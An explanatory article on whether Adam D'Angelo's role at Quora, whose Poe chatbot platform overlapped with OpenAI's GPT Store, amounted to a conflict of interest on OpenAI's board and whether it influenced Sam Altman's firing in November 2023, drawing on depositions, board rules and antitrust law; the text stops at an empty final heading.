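# Adam D'Angelo, Poe and the GPT Store: the conflict-of-interest debate at OpenAI

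## Poe, the GPT Store and OpenAI's board in autumn 2023

Adam D'Angelo is an American technology entrepreneur. He was Facebook's chief technology officer from 2006 to 2008, co-founded the question-and-answer website Quora in 2009, and joined the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in 2018. In autumn 2023 he was still an OpenAI director and Quora's chief executive, and Quora was selling Poe, a subscription service for talking to chatbots. On 6 November 2023 OpenAI announced a product that did several of the same things. Eleven days later D'Angelo and three other directors removed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive, but Altman returned within days.

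People debating D'Angelo's position have tended to treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. The first is that he had a conflict of interest, meaning that another interest or duty could affect a decision he had to make for OpenAI, whether or not it did. The second is that he or OpenAI managed that conflict badly. The third, and most serious, is that the conflict influenced his vote against Altman. All three start from the same facts about who sat on the board and how far Poe and the GPT Store overlapped.

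### The board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it restructured to raise capital but left the nonprofit in control. In its statement on Altman's removal, OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit's board as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". The directors could therefore dismiss the chief executive of a fast-growing company without asking its investors.

Tech.co's *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise* lists the six members of the board in early November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the co-founder and president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and the co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were D'Angelo, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI called these three "independent directors" and said they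 held no equity in the company.

Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to remove Altman. If removal required a majority of all six directors, as is usual, all four votes were needed.

### How Poe works

Poe offers chatbots that run on many companies' models through one app and one subscription. VentureBeat's *Poe wants to be the app store of conversational AI* dates its launch to late 2022, while PYMNTS gives February 2023. By autumn 2023 its models included OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, and a subscription cost $20 a month.

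D'Angelo told VentureBeat that Quora, which did not develop those models, paid OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for inference, the computing work that produces each answer. Poe subscribers paid Quora, and OpenAI charged Quora when they used GPT-4. Quora was therefore OpenAI's customer before OpenAI had a bot-building product that competed with Poe.

In April 2023 Quora opened Poe to bots that outsiders made. Poe, in a later guide for creators, describes two ways to build one:

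- **Prompt bots** consist of plain-text instructions laid over an existing bot. Someone who wants a mathematics tutor picks a base, say Claude or GPT-4, and writes that the bot should give hints before answers and check each step. The base model then follows those instructions in every conversation. Its maker needs no code.
- **Server bots** run on the developer's own machines. Poe forwards each message to the developer's server, code there works out a reply, and Poe shows it to the user. The code can draw on a model that the developer trained, or it can call other bots on Poe.

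The server route opened Poe to new models as well as new instructions. "Anyone can go and hook up a new model," D'Angelo told VentureBeat, citing a version of the Mistral model that Fireworks.ai had tuned and put on the platform.

A chatbot's developer normally pays more as usage grows, but Poe took over most of that cost. Poe's *How we cover your costs* states that Quora intends to cover all model inference costs for any bot on the platform. If a bot gets its answers by calling other bots on Poe, Poe automatically pays for those calls. A developer who needs a model that Poe does not carry must make an arrangement with the company.

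### What Quora paid creators

On 25 October 2023, D'Angelo announced that Quora would start paying people who built bots on Poe. PYMNTS reported that when a bot led someone to subscribe to Poe, its creator would receive a share of the revenue from that subscriber. Prompt bots and server bots both qualified. Only US residents could take part at first, with other countries to follow. Quora also promised to add a fee for each message, which creators would set themselves.

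D'Angelo told VentureBeat that the standard payment scheme was partly a way to avoid negotiating individual contracts. Quora had negotiated with the large model companies one at a time, but it could not do the same with thousands or millions of small ones.

Tech.co's *How to Make Money With Poe AI*, written in April 2024, gives the share as up to $20 for each new subscriber, the price of one month of Poe.

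Quora was in effect offering bot creators up to $20, a month's subscription revenue, for each subscriber they brought in. A creator whose bot brought in 100 subscribers would earn at most $2,000, and less if Quora paid less than the maximum for some of them. If all 100 paid $20 a month for a year, Quora would take in $24,000, twelve times the creator's maximum. If all 100 cancelled after the first month, the creator's maximum would equal everything they had paid.

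Under the October terms, a bot that thousands of existing subscribers used every day earned its creator nothing unless it prompted someone new to sign up. Quora introduced the per-message fee in April 2024, which let creators earn from existing subscribers too. Users spend points that come with their subscription, and creators receive dollars. If the same 100 subscribers each sent 300 messages a month to a bot, at an illustrative price of one cent a message, the creator would earn $300 a month for as long as they kept using it. D'Angelo said the fee mattered most for bots with "significant server costs", such as those whose developers rent their own processors, according to *Poe Rolls Out ‘Price Per Message’ Generative AI Chatbot Monetization* (2024). In November 2023, however, Quora had only promised the fee, and it still paid creators only for new subscribers.

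### What OpenAI announced at DevDay

OpenAI held DevDay, its first developer conference, in San Francisco on 6 November 2023. *Introducing GPTs* (2023), the announcement relevant to Poe, introduced customized versions of ChatGPT called GPTs. To build one, a user describes in ordinary conversation what it should do, supplies instructions and any extra knowledge it needs, and chooses abilities such as searching the web, making images or analyzing data. OpenAI presented GPTs as a replacement for the lists of carefully written prompts that its keenest users kept and pasted into ChatGPT by hand.

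Builders with some technical skill could also give a GPT "actions", which connect it to an outside service through an API, the interface that lets one program use another. OpenAI's examples included a travel database and an email inbox. Builders could not read other people's conversations with their GPTs. VentureBeat reported that within the week OpenAI had released GPTs to every subscriber to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version for individuals.

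OpenAI said the GPT Store would launch "later this month". It would offer GPTs from verified builders, with search and leaderboards, and OpenAI would highlight its favorites in categories such as productivity and education. OpenAI wrote only that builders would be able to earn money "in the coming months", based on how many people used their GPTs. Axios' *OpenAI creates a market for sharing custom versions of ChatGPT* (2023) reported that, according to the company, very successful creators could make hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, but found no details of how the revenue share would work.

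Altman gave reporters some details after the keynote, which Heath (2023) recounts in *OpenAI wants to be the App Store of AI*. He said OpenAI would begin by sharing part of its overall subscription revenue, with tiers based on the number of active users and bonuses for certain categories. He expected the arrangement "to evolve a lot" in the store's first months. He said subscriptions to individual GPTs might come later if people wanted them, but he was not sure about one-off fees. After also talking to other OpenAI employees, Heath concluded that the company was still working out the finances.

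### Where the products overlapped

The table compares the two as they stood in the week of DevDay, except that Poe's means of discovery come from its later guide.

| | Poe | GPTs and the GPT Store |
|---|---|---|
| Who can build | Anyone with an account can make a prompt bot; server bots need programming | Paying ChatGPT users, without code; only verified builders appear in the store |
| Which models | OpenAI's, Anthropic's, Google's, Meta's and others that developers connect | OpenAI's |
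| Who pays | Subscribers pay Quora, and Quora pays the model companies | Subscribers pay OpenAI, which runs its own models |
| How creators earn | A share of revenue from each new subscriber, for US residents; a per-message fee promised | A share of subscription revenue according to use; rate and start date open |
| How users find bots | Poe's recommendations and shared chats | Shared links at first, then search, leaderboards and OpenAI's own picks |

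Poe's prompt bots competed most directly with OpenAI's GPTs. Both are sets of written instructions for a model that somebody else trained, and both suit people who cannot program. The instructions for the mathematics tutor would have worked in either place with little change. Quora and OpenAI therefore wanted the same amateur builders, and each wanted those builders' audiences to subscribe. The press also described the two companies' ambitions in the same way, using "app store" in both the VentureBeat headline about Poe and the headline on Heath's article about OpenAI.

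ChatGPT had far more users than Poe. Altman said on stage that it had 100 million weekly users, according to Semafor's *OpenAI pitches cheaper and more customizable versions of ChatGPT*, while a report on Poe five months later put its users in the "millions". However, Heath notes that only people with a paid ChatGPT subscription could use a GPT, so the gap in potential customers was smaller.

Quora had already published payment terms for Poe and begun to pay, while OpenAI had announced that it would pay but was still deciding how. Quora's October terms favoured bots that brought in new users, whereas OpenAI planned to reward those that people kept using. OpenAI's plan was closer to the per-message fee that Quora had promised but not yet introduced.

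Poe offered a much wider choice of models than the GPT Store. A GPT was a version of ChatGPT, so it was no use to someone who wanted to compare Claude's answer with GPT-4's, or to a small company with its own model to sell. Poe advertises itself to creators as a "neutral platform" because they can change the model underneath a bot when a better one appears. The GPT Store also had no real equivalent of Poe's server bots. A GPT could use an action to fetch data or carry out a task, but ChatGPT still handled the conversation. OpenAI, however, sought corporate customers whom Poe's creator programme did not address. It let businesses build GPTs for internal use and named Amgen, Bain and Square as companies already doing so.

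Altman advised developers not to build "a thin wrapper on top of OpenAI", because OpenAI planned to add the obvious features itself. This applied to part of Poe's business, since a prompt bot that runs on GPT-4 is about as thin as a wrapper can be. But Poe also sold access to models from OpenAI's competitors, which made it harder to replace with a new ChatGPT feature.

Although DevDay gave Poe a new competitor, Quora stood to gain from the event as an OpenAI customer. Axios reported that OpenAI cut the prices it charged other companies for its models and introduced GPT-4 Turbo, which it described as cheaper and more capable than its predecessor. Quora paid these prices whenever Poe's users chose an OpenAI model.

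### Three dates

Poe and ChatGPT had been growing more similar for some time. Poe had hosted user-made bots since April 2023, and in July OpenAI introduced Custom Instructions, which let people set standing preferences for ChatGPT. The events at the centre of the later conflict-of-interest debate took place within 23 days.

Quora launched creator monetization on Poe on 25 October 2023. Twelve days later, at DevDay on 6 November, OpenAI announced GPTs, the GPT Store and its plan to pay builders. On 17 November, OpenAI announced that Altman was leaving as chief executive and as a director, and that Brockman would step down as chairman. The board's stated reason for Altman's departure was that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Paying ChatGPT users could already build GPTs by then, but the store had not opened. It opened two months behind schedule, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches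 GPT Store but revenue sharing is still to come* reported that revenue sharing had not yet begun.

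## What kind of conflict of interest D'Angelo had

A conflict of interest depends on a person's position, not their conduct. Suppose a school board member owns a bus company. Her conflict is potential when she joins the board, since it may one day need buses. It becomes actual when the board invites bids and her company submits one, even if she always chooses the cheapest bidder. If the company instead belonged to an old business partner and she earned nothing from it, parents might still doubt her vote, but the conflict would be only apparent.

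After returning as chief executive, Altman (2023) wrote of D'Angelo's "potential conflict". The phrase fits 2018, when D'Angelo joined the board and Quora had no chatbot. By 2023 D'Angelo had an actual conflict when the board discussed model prices or ChatGPT's next features, because Quora was buying OpenAI's models and selling Poe, and those discussions could directly affect Quora's income.

### Loyalty to a mission

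Directors owe a duty of loyalty to the organization they serve. They must make decisions for its benefit rather than their own or another company's, and they may not use its confidential information for private ends. D'Angelo owed a similar duty to Quora as its chief executive, so he would have had a conflict even if he had owned no Quora shares.

In a business, directors' loyalty usually means looking after the shareholders' investment, but OpenAI's directors ran a nonprofit and owed their loyalty to its purpose. When OpenAI (2019) announced its for-profit arm, it said that investors and employees had to agree in writing that the company's Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. After a group led by Elon Musk bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, Fortune (2025) wrote that the board therefore had no duty to take the best price.

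D'Angelo's conflict is harder to judge than one at an ordinary software company. If a director there delayed a profitable product that competed with his own firm, shareholders could point to the lost sales. An OpenAI director could delay the same product because he thought it unsafe, and be doing his job. OpenAI's directors also did not have to beat every competitor. Under the Charter, as quoted by critics of OpenAI's later restructuring in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, the mission is fulfilled if OpenAI's work "aids others" in achieving it. A director who delayed a product for Quora's sake would still breach his duty, but outsiders could not tell his vote from a sincere one.

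### Customer, distributor and competitor

Boards approve strategy and budgets, question executives and choose the chief executive, but they rarely set prices or approve features themselves. They may also see plans before the public does. Quora dealt with OpenAI in three ways, and each gave D'Angelo a different stake in the board's work.

As a customer, Quora wanted low prices, generous usage limits and early access to new models. A director with those interests might press OpenAI to give scarce computing power to outside developers instead of ChatGPT. A company that knew of the DevDay price cuts in advance could also have profited by putting off a long contract with another supplier or promising bot creators more. Customers generally want their suppliers to do well, so this is the mildest of Quora's three conflicts. Even so, the investor Reid Hoffman left OpenAI's board in March 2023 because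 he wanted to invest in companies that use its technology, according to Meyer's *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards* (2023).

Quora also distributed the models of OpenAI's competitors. D'Angelo told Semafor in April 2023 that Poe was like a game console or a web browser, which software makers want to be on because the users are there. He did not expect a single winner among AI models. Quora stood to gain if he was right, since someone who needs three companies' models has more reason to pay for Poe than someone who needs one. A director in this position might resist keeping OpenAI's best features exclusive to ChatGPT. He might also be less keen than his colleagues for OpenAI to get far ahead of other laboratories, though this incentive is weaker. Knowing OpenAI's release dates would have helped Quora bargain with Anthropic or Google. D'Angelo also said he had talked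 to many AI companies, so he could have learned about competitors' unreleased models while serving on OpenAI's board.

The conflict was sharpest over bot builders and subscribers, whom both companies wanted. Quora would have preferred a GPT Store that opened late, paid little and offered less. OpenAI's product plans would also have been most valuable to Quora in this area. A company that knew in September that a store was coming in November could start paying creators in October, sign up the popular ones and set a rate for the newcomer to match. This does not establish that D'Angelo had such information or passed it on. Charles Elson, who founded a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, gave Meyer a strict rule for such cases, though he was discussing directors of Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet: "You cannot compete with the company on whose board you sit."

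A Poe subscriber could be a gain or a loss to OpenAI, depending on whether they would otherwise have paid for ChatGPT Plus, which also cost $20 a month. Suppose Quora paid OpenAI $8 a month, an invented figure, for one subscriber's GPT-4 answers and kept $12 before its other costs. If that person moved to ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's monthly revenue from them would rise from $8 to $20, and Quora would lose its $12. But if they would never have paid for ChatGPT, Poe was bringing OpenAI an extra $8 a month. D'Angelo declined to give Semafor any subscription figures, and even those would not have shown how many subscribers would otherwise have paid for ChatGPT.

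### Three imagined directors

An OpenAI director might run a tutoring company that pays for GPT-4, a laboratory that trains and sells its own chatbot, or a company that resells every laboratory's models and lets users build bots on them.

| Matter before the board | Runs only a customer | Runs only a competitor | Resells every laboratory's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices for outside developers | Wants them low | Wants them high | Wants them low |
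| Better OpenAI models | In favour | Against | In favour, if other laboratories keep up |
| Features only in ChatGPT | Against, if the tutoring company could use them | Against, if they draw users away | Against |
| A store for custom bots | Indifferent, or glad of a new outlet | Against | Against |

All three have a conflict of interest. The tutoring company's head has one mainly when the board discusses the terms on which OpenAI sells its models. The laboratory's head has one on almost everything the board discusses, and usually wants OpenAI to do worse. The reseller has a customer's interests on prices and a competitor's interests on the store.

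D'Angelo's conflict was most like a reseller's. He wanted good, cheap models from OpenAI, and after DevDay he had reason to want its bot store to fail. His conflict had grown since 2018, although he still held the same two positions, because Quora and OpenAI had moved into the same business.

### Why OpenAI called him independent

OpenAI judged directors' independence by employment and equity. The rules it published in 2019 allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake in the for-profit company, and barred those directors from voting when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Fortune (2023) reported that by the time of Altman's firing, no board member could hold a financial interest in OpenAI. That rule seems to have covered only direct holdings, since Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Board Removes CEO Sam Altman* notes that Altman had an indirect stake through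 the startup investor Y Combinator.

These rules guarded against directors who would get rich if OpenAI put profit before safety. D'Angelo's interest was in a different company, one that could gain when an OpenAI product failed, and the rules did not cover that kind of interest. Judged only on employment and equity, the head of Google's AI laboratory could have qualified as an independent director of OpenAI.

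OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 also counts all three voting board members, who by then included D'Angelo, as independent. On the return, OpenAI answered "No" to whether the organization had done business with a director, or with a company in which directors and other insiders held more than 35%. Quora could still have been a large customer, because the return covers only the nonprofit, which reported no revenue from services, while OpenAI's for-profit companies sold access to the models.

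OpenAI was not unusual in overlooking competition. Meyer explains that listed American companies must disclose significant transactions with a director's other firm, but they need not disclose that the two firms compete.

### What the law forbade

A director may not personally take a business opportunity that belongs to the company. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's leading case is *Guth v. Loft* (1939). Charles Guth, the president of the sweets company Loft, used its money and staff to build up Pepsi-Cola and kept the shares, which the court made him hand over. In such cases, Delaware judges ask whether the company could have afforded the opportunity, whether it was in the company's line of business, whether the company had a claim to it or expected to get it, and whether taking it put the director's interests in conflict with the company's.

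Such a claim against Poe looks weak, based on what D'Angelo has said in public. He told Semafor that Quora began building the app in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and that the idea came from using the laboratories' models. At that time OpenAI sold models to developers and had no chatbot app. OpenAI also could not easily claim the idea of paying bot creators, since app stores had shared revenue with developers for years. But D'Angelo said in the same interview that the board seat appealed to him partly because it would let him "keep tabs on the world of AI". The claim would be much stronger if OpenAI's directors had seen plans for a consumer chatbot before August 2022.

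Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law of 1914, bars a person from being a director or officer of two competing corporations at once. The ban is not limited to publicly traded companies, so D'Angelo was not exempt merely because Quora and OpenAI were private. Meyer, writing in Fortune, said it covers only public companies and so does not reach startups such as OpenAI, but the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* applies it to "any two corporations", other than banks and trust companies, that compete and exceed a certain size. Competition Policy International's *Antitrust Chronicle* (2023) likewise describes a ban on shared directors "between competing corporations", with some exceptions, and adds that US regulators had recently announced an aggressive approach to enforcing it.

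D'Angelo was probably outside the ban for another reason. It applies only if each corporation has capital, surplus and undivided profits above a threshold, which the statute sets at $10 million and adjusts every year. In 2023 the threshold was about $45 million. The OpenAI nonprofit was below that, with net assets of $18.6 million at the start of the year according to its tax return, though a regulator might argue for counting the much larger companies it controlled.

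The law also allows a shared director when the competition is small. The exemption applies if either corporation's competing sales are below $1 million (adjusted to about $4.5 million in 2023) or below 2% of its total sales, or if competing sales are below 4% of total sales at both. These tests use sales from the last completed financial year. If both companies used calendar years, the relevant year in November 2023 was 2022. Competing chatbot sales that year must have been close to zero, because ChatGPT was free and Poe had barely been released.

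A director who was eligible when chosen may also stay for a year after a change in either company's business makes him ineligible. OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Plus in February 2023. Even if the year began then, it had not run out when the board fired Altman that November. The exceptions for small sales would have protected D'Angelo less in 2024, after both companies had collected subscription revenue for most of a year.

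### Who called it a conflict

Poe had a reputation as a competitor to ChatGPT long before DevDay. When the app opened to the public, the newsletter of Product Hunt, a site that showcases new products, called it a "chatGPT challenger". After the firing, the newsletter Ben's Bites summarized a Bloomberg profile of D'Angelo and described him as "running a company that competes with ChatGPT".

Some critics overstated the conflict. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *I volunteer to take Adam D’Angelo’s spot on the Board of Directors*, the technology officer of an education company wrote that D'Angelo "has a model that competes with OpenAI" and that this was a conflict of interest. Quora had a competing product, Poe, but the main models on it came from other companies, including OpenAI. Search Engine Journal reported a more accurate version from a live discussion on X, where participants pointed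 out that Poe had offered custom bots months before OpenAI announced GPTs. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus later recalled that blaming the whole crisis on D'Angelo's conflict had been "wildly popular" on X. That explanation is a claim about D'Angelo's motive, and an overlap between products isn't enough to support it.

D'Angelo has played down the competition. According to Best of AI's summary of a 2024 TechCrunch interview, he saw more room for collaboration with OpenAI than for competition and called Quora a "big customer". There is a reasonable case for his view, since Poe was small compared with ChatGPT, the GPT Store had not opened when the board voted, and every GPT-4 answer on Poe earned OpenAI money. Even Altman, whom the board had removed, wrote that having a customer on the board had been helpful.

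But a good customer can also be a competitor, and D'Angelo had expected Poe and OpenAI to compete. In April 2023 he told Semafor that AI laboratories often lacked the "consumer DNA" to build a good internet product, a gap Poe was meant to fill, but that OpenAI would eventually be able to build one.

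## Whether the conflict influenced Altman's firing

In the days after the firing, a claim spread on X that D'Angelo had voted to remove Altman because OpenAI's new store for custom bots, which Altman had just announced, threatened Poe. Marcus, who rejected the claim, described it as the view that the drama was "caused by a conflict of interest on the part of Adam D'Angelo".

The claim that D'Angelo's conflict of interest influenced Altman's firing was speculation. People inferred it from the similarity between the two products and the eleven days between DevDay and the board's vote. For it to be true, the GPT Store had to threaten Poe, D'Angelo had to expect that removing Altman would help Poe, that expectation had to motivate his vote, and his vote had to affect the outcome.

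### How much the store threatened Poe

OpenAI was trying to attract the same amateur builders as Quora. It offered them a far larger audience and promised to pay them, so a chief executive in D'Angelo's place would have had good reason to worry.

How much D'Angelo should have worried is less clear. The store had not yet opened, and it would not offer as wide a choice of models as Poe. In January 2024, when Altman was back in charge and the store was about to open, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz put $75 million into Quora, and D'Angelo said most of it would go to Poe's bot creators. The firm evidently thought Poe could do well with Altman running OpenAI.

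### What Quora could gain from Altman's removal

Altman had presented the GPT Store himself, so a director who wanted to stop it might have started by removing him. The firing did delay the store. OpenAI had promised to open it in November 2023, but told builders in December that unexpected events had kept the company busy. The store opened on 10 January 2024, about six weeks late.

But customers already had access to GPTs, and the people the board chose to replace Altman were unlikely to withdraw them. Its first choice was Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who would have been an odd choice if the board wanted to stop a store for amateur builders. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, published some of her messages from the evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In a 2022 exchange about open-source competitors, Murati wrote that people were "hungry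 to build things" and that OpenAI should bring its technology "to as many people as possible".

Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, replaced Murati on 19 November. He wrote on X that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercializing OpenAI's models. After Toner left the board, Robison (2023) reported that she also denied the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI's work. Both had reasons to say so, since Shear was trying to keep staff from leaving and Toner was defending her vote. Shear's statement is the stronger evidence because the directors were still in office and could have contradicted him.

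Quora also depended on OpenAI staying in business. Within three days of the firing, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Poe could have lost access to GPT-4 if the company collapsed. To use invented figures, suppose Quora would gain $1 million if the GPT Store ended and lose $5 million if Poe lost GPT-4. Even if removing Altman was certain to end the store, Quora would expect to lose money once the chance of losing GPT-4 passed one in five.

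Quora's reliance on OpenAI would have deterred D'Angelo from firing Altman only if he expected the firing to harm OpenAI, and he may not have. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the firing for OpenAI, concluded that the board did not realize it would destabilize the company (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*). Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

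The directors' merger talks with Anthropic are some evidence against the claim that D'Angelo's interest in Poe motivated the firing. On the weekend after Altman was fired, they discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever was unhappy with the idea but recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The merger would probably have hurt Poe, because Quora would have had to buy both GPT-4 and Claude from one supplier, with less room to bargain. Sutskever remembered Toner as the most supportive and did not describe D'Angelo's view separately, so this is only modest evidence about D'Angelo.

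The GPT Store was slow to develop as a competitor to Poe. In March 2024, four months after Altman's return, OpenAI was still testing payments with a small group of American builders. In October 2025, it gave outside developers another way to reach ChatGPT's users, through apps that run inside a conversation. D'Angelo could not have known any of this when he voted to remove Altman. But most of the delay in payments occurred while Altman was in charge, so his removal cannot explain much of it.

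### The directors' reasons

The board said it fired Altman because he had not been consistently candid with it. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports a fuller account that Toner gave in May 2024. She said Altman had withheld information for years and sometimes lied outright, and that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She said "all four of us who fired him" had concluded that they could not believe what he told them. The four include D'Angelo, though this is Toner's description of his thinking, not his own.

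McCauley was more specific under oath. In deposition excerpts that Heath published, she agreed that six incidents had counted against Altman:

- He dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He told the board that the safety reviewers had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without a joint safety review.
- He did not tell the board about ChatGPT before its release.
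- He misreported the legal department's view on whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review.
- He falsely said that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board.

None of the six items is about GPTs or the store. Several also long predate DevDay. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, dates the false statement about the three enhancements to winter 2022. Toner later learned that the safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved only one of them. The item closest to DevDay is about GPT-4 Turbo, whose launch there helped Quora by cutting Poe's costs.

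Sutskever had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Murati. In April 2026 The New Yorker described a dossier of about 70 pages. Sutskever had written a similar memo about Brockman, which may explain the difference in length. The magazine's reporters also drew on memos by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, and called the material "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

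Some of this evidence was weak. Sutskever admitted that he had relied on Murati's word for several accusations and had not checked them with the people involved. He also said the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced. These are good reasons to doubt that the board judged Altman fairly, but they are much weaker evidence about D'Angelo's motive, since he could have sincerely believed the memo even though it was badly checked.

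WilmerHale's lawyers examined 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. According to OpenAI's published summary, they found that a "breakdown in trust" had led to the firing, and they ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances and its statements to investors or customers as causes. This finding is compatible with McCauley's list, much of which is about safety reviews, because her complaint was that Altman had misinformed the board about the reviews, which is a matter of trust even if every product was safe.

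The review is more compatible than the directors' own accounts with the claim that a conflict of interest influenced the firing. It found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", so the directors had a choice, and a private interest could have swayed one who was undecided. Gerut also noted that the summary did not explain what caused the loss of trust.

The timing is some evidence against the claim that the conflict influenced Altman's firing. Toner said the board was already talking "pretty seriously" about firing Altman when he tried to push her out over a paper she had published in October 2023. The paper had compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. The announcement of the GPT Store at DevDay therefore cannot have started the discussions. However, as a director, D'Angelo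 might have known about the store before the public did, so Poe could still have been one of his reasons.

### What the lawsuit revealed about D'Angelo

D'Angelo did more than vote to fire Altman. Sutskever testified that the independent directors had asked him to prepare his memo, and that the request had "most likely" come from D'Angelo, who asked whether he had screenshots. Asking for screenshots doesn't reveal D'Angelo's motive, since a director looking for a pretext would want them, but so would a careful director who had just heard that the chief executive was a liar.

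In her deposition, Toner said Altman emailed the board in April 2023, the month Quora opened Poe to outsiders' bots, to say that D'Angelo's conflict had grown too large and that he seemed to need to step down. Toner objected that Quora was not training its own models. Brockman then gave a different reason, that D'Angelo being both a customer and a director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI. Toner persuaded Altman to talk to D'Angelo first. She later heard that Altman had never tried to resolve the communication problem with D'Angelo and had complained only that Poe used models from Anthropic, a competitor.

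Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to remove D'Angelo, who had begun to supervise them more closely. By her account, he became more engaged after OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 to the board in summer 2022, because the technology was advancing. His interest may also have grown because his own company, Quora, started building Poe in August 2022, which made a close view of OpenAI's progress more useful to it.

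The April episode supports both sides of the debate. Poe had caused trouble between Altman and D'Angelo seven months before DevDay, and D'Angelo may have resented the attempt to remove him, though it isn't clear when he learned of it. But the episode also gave him a reason to distrust Altman that had nothing to do with the GPT Store. If Toner is right, Altman gave the board one objection to Poe and D'Angelo another.

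D'Angelo had other complaints, which his colleagues shared. At a dinner, founders and investors asked him how OpenAI's startup fund worked and whether it was fair to OpenAI's own investors. He emailed the board to find out, and the directors learned from the replies that Altman owned the fund. D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley also objected when Altman proposed a large campaign contribution to Will Hurd, a politician and former OpenAI director whom Altman expected to rejoin the board. Toner thought the contribution would compromise the board's independence.

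On this evidence, D'Angelo probably voted for much the same reasons as the others. Most of the evidence comes from people who voted with him and have their own decision to defend. But Toner and McCauley gave their depositions under oath, two years later, and had no stake in Poe.

### Four votes out of six

OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of the directors to remove any one of them without warning or a formal meeting. The board had six directors, so removal required four votes, and four directors voted against Altman. If D'Angelo had voted the other way, the board would have split three to three and Altman would have stayed. If he had abstained, the three remaining votes against Altman would also have fallen short, provided the rule still required a majority of all six.

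D'Angelo's vote was therefore decisive, but so were the votes of Sutskever, Toner and McCauley. None of those three had a stake in Poe, and Sutskever had a great deal to lose. Heath reported that a text message among the lawsuit's exhibits put Sutskever's vested OpenAI shares at about $4 billion. Even if Poe was D'Angelo's only reason, it cannot explain why the other three joined him. Poe caused the firing only if D'Angelo would have voted to keep Altman had Quora never built it, and nothing in the published testimony suggests that he would have.

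### A struggle over board seats

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, proposed a different explanation, that Altman had used Toner's paper as a pretext to expel her and take permanent control of the board. The programmer Willison (2023) quoted it on 22 November, the day Altman was reinstated.

The vote count makes this plausible. If Altman could count on Brockman and Sutskever, the board was split three to three, with D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner on the other side. If Toner left, Altman's side would hold three of the remaining five seats, enough to choose her replacement and then add more allies. If she refused to resign, he needed a fourth vote to remove her, from either D'Angelo or McCauley. A false report that McCauley already wanted Toner gone would have been useful to him.

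Gwern wrote this years before the testimony became public, and the testimony supports much of it. Toner testified that Altman had helped deadlock the board over a new safety expert and had mostly proposed candidates with commercial startup backgrounds. Sutskever said that at one point he had supported removing Toner. He also agreed that he had been waiting for a board majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which a series of departures had produced.

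The testimony also changes Gwern's account in two ways. Altman tried to remove D'Angelo in April 2023, so the struggle was under way long before Toner's paper. And Altman probably didn't have a majority, because he needed Sutskever's vote and Sutskever already wanted him removed. Gwern allowed for this by referring to the votes Altman "(thought he) had".

This explanation is much better supported than the motive claim, and it does not require the directors to have lied about candour. A chief executive who misrepresents one director's views to get rid of another gives the board reason to distrust him and to act quickly. D'Angelo could also have had a selfish motive unrelated to his chatbot business. He may have wanted to protect his board seat, since Altman had tried to remove him once and might try again.

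### What Altman and D'Angelo said

Marcus argued that Altman himself had refuted the Poe theory. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Altman publicly backed him after the crisis. Marcus asked whether that would have happened if D'Angelo had voted without a legitimate reason. He also pointed out that Altman had given up his board seat and agreed to an investigation, which an entirely blameless man might have refused.

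Altman's support came with a settlement, which weakens this argument. He needed a deal with the old board to get his job back, D'Angelo's continued seat was part of that deal, and a public quarrel would have endangered it. Altman's kind words in November are also hard to reconcile with his email of April 2023. He may just have been being diplomatic, but if he meant them, the conflict he cited in April looks more like the excuse Toner took it for.

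D'Angelo has said little in public about the vote. Heath named seven people whose partial depositions the court had unsealed by January 2026, and D'Angelo was not among them. His comments on Poe and OpenAI, including his later remark that he saw more room for collaboration than competition, do not explain his vote.

D'Angelo's most relevant statement came in January 2023, ten months before the firing, when he told Forbes that he saw no outcome in which OpenAI became one of the five biggest technology companies, and that he hoped it could do more good than another corporation of that size. If he believed this, he could have objected to Altman's commercial plans on principle. But Quora was already testing Poe with invited users, and it also stood to gain if OpenAI stayed small.

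## How the conflict was handled, and D'Angelo's continued seat

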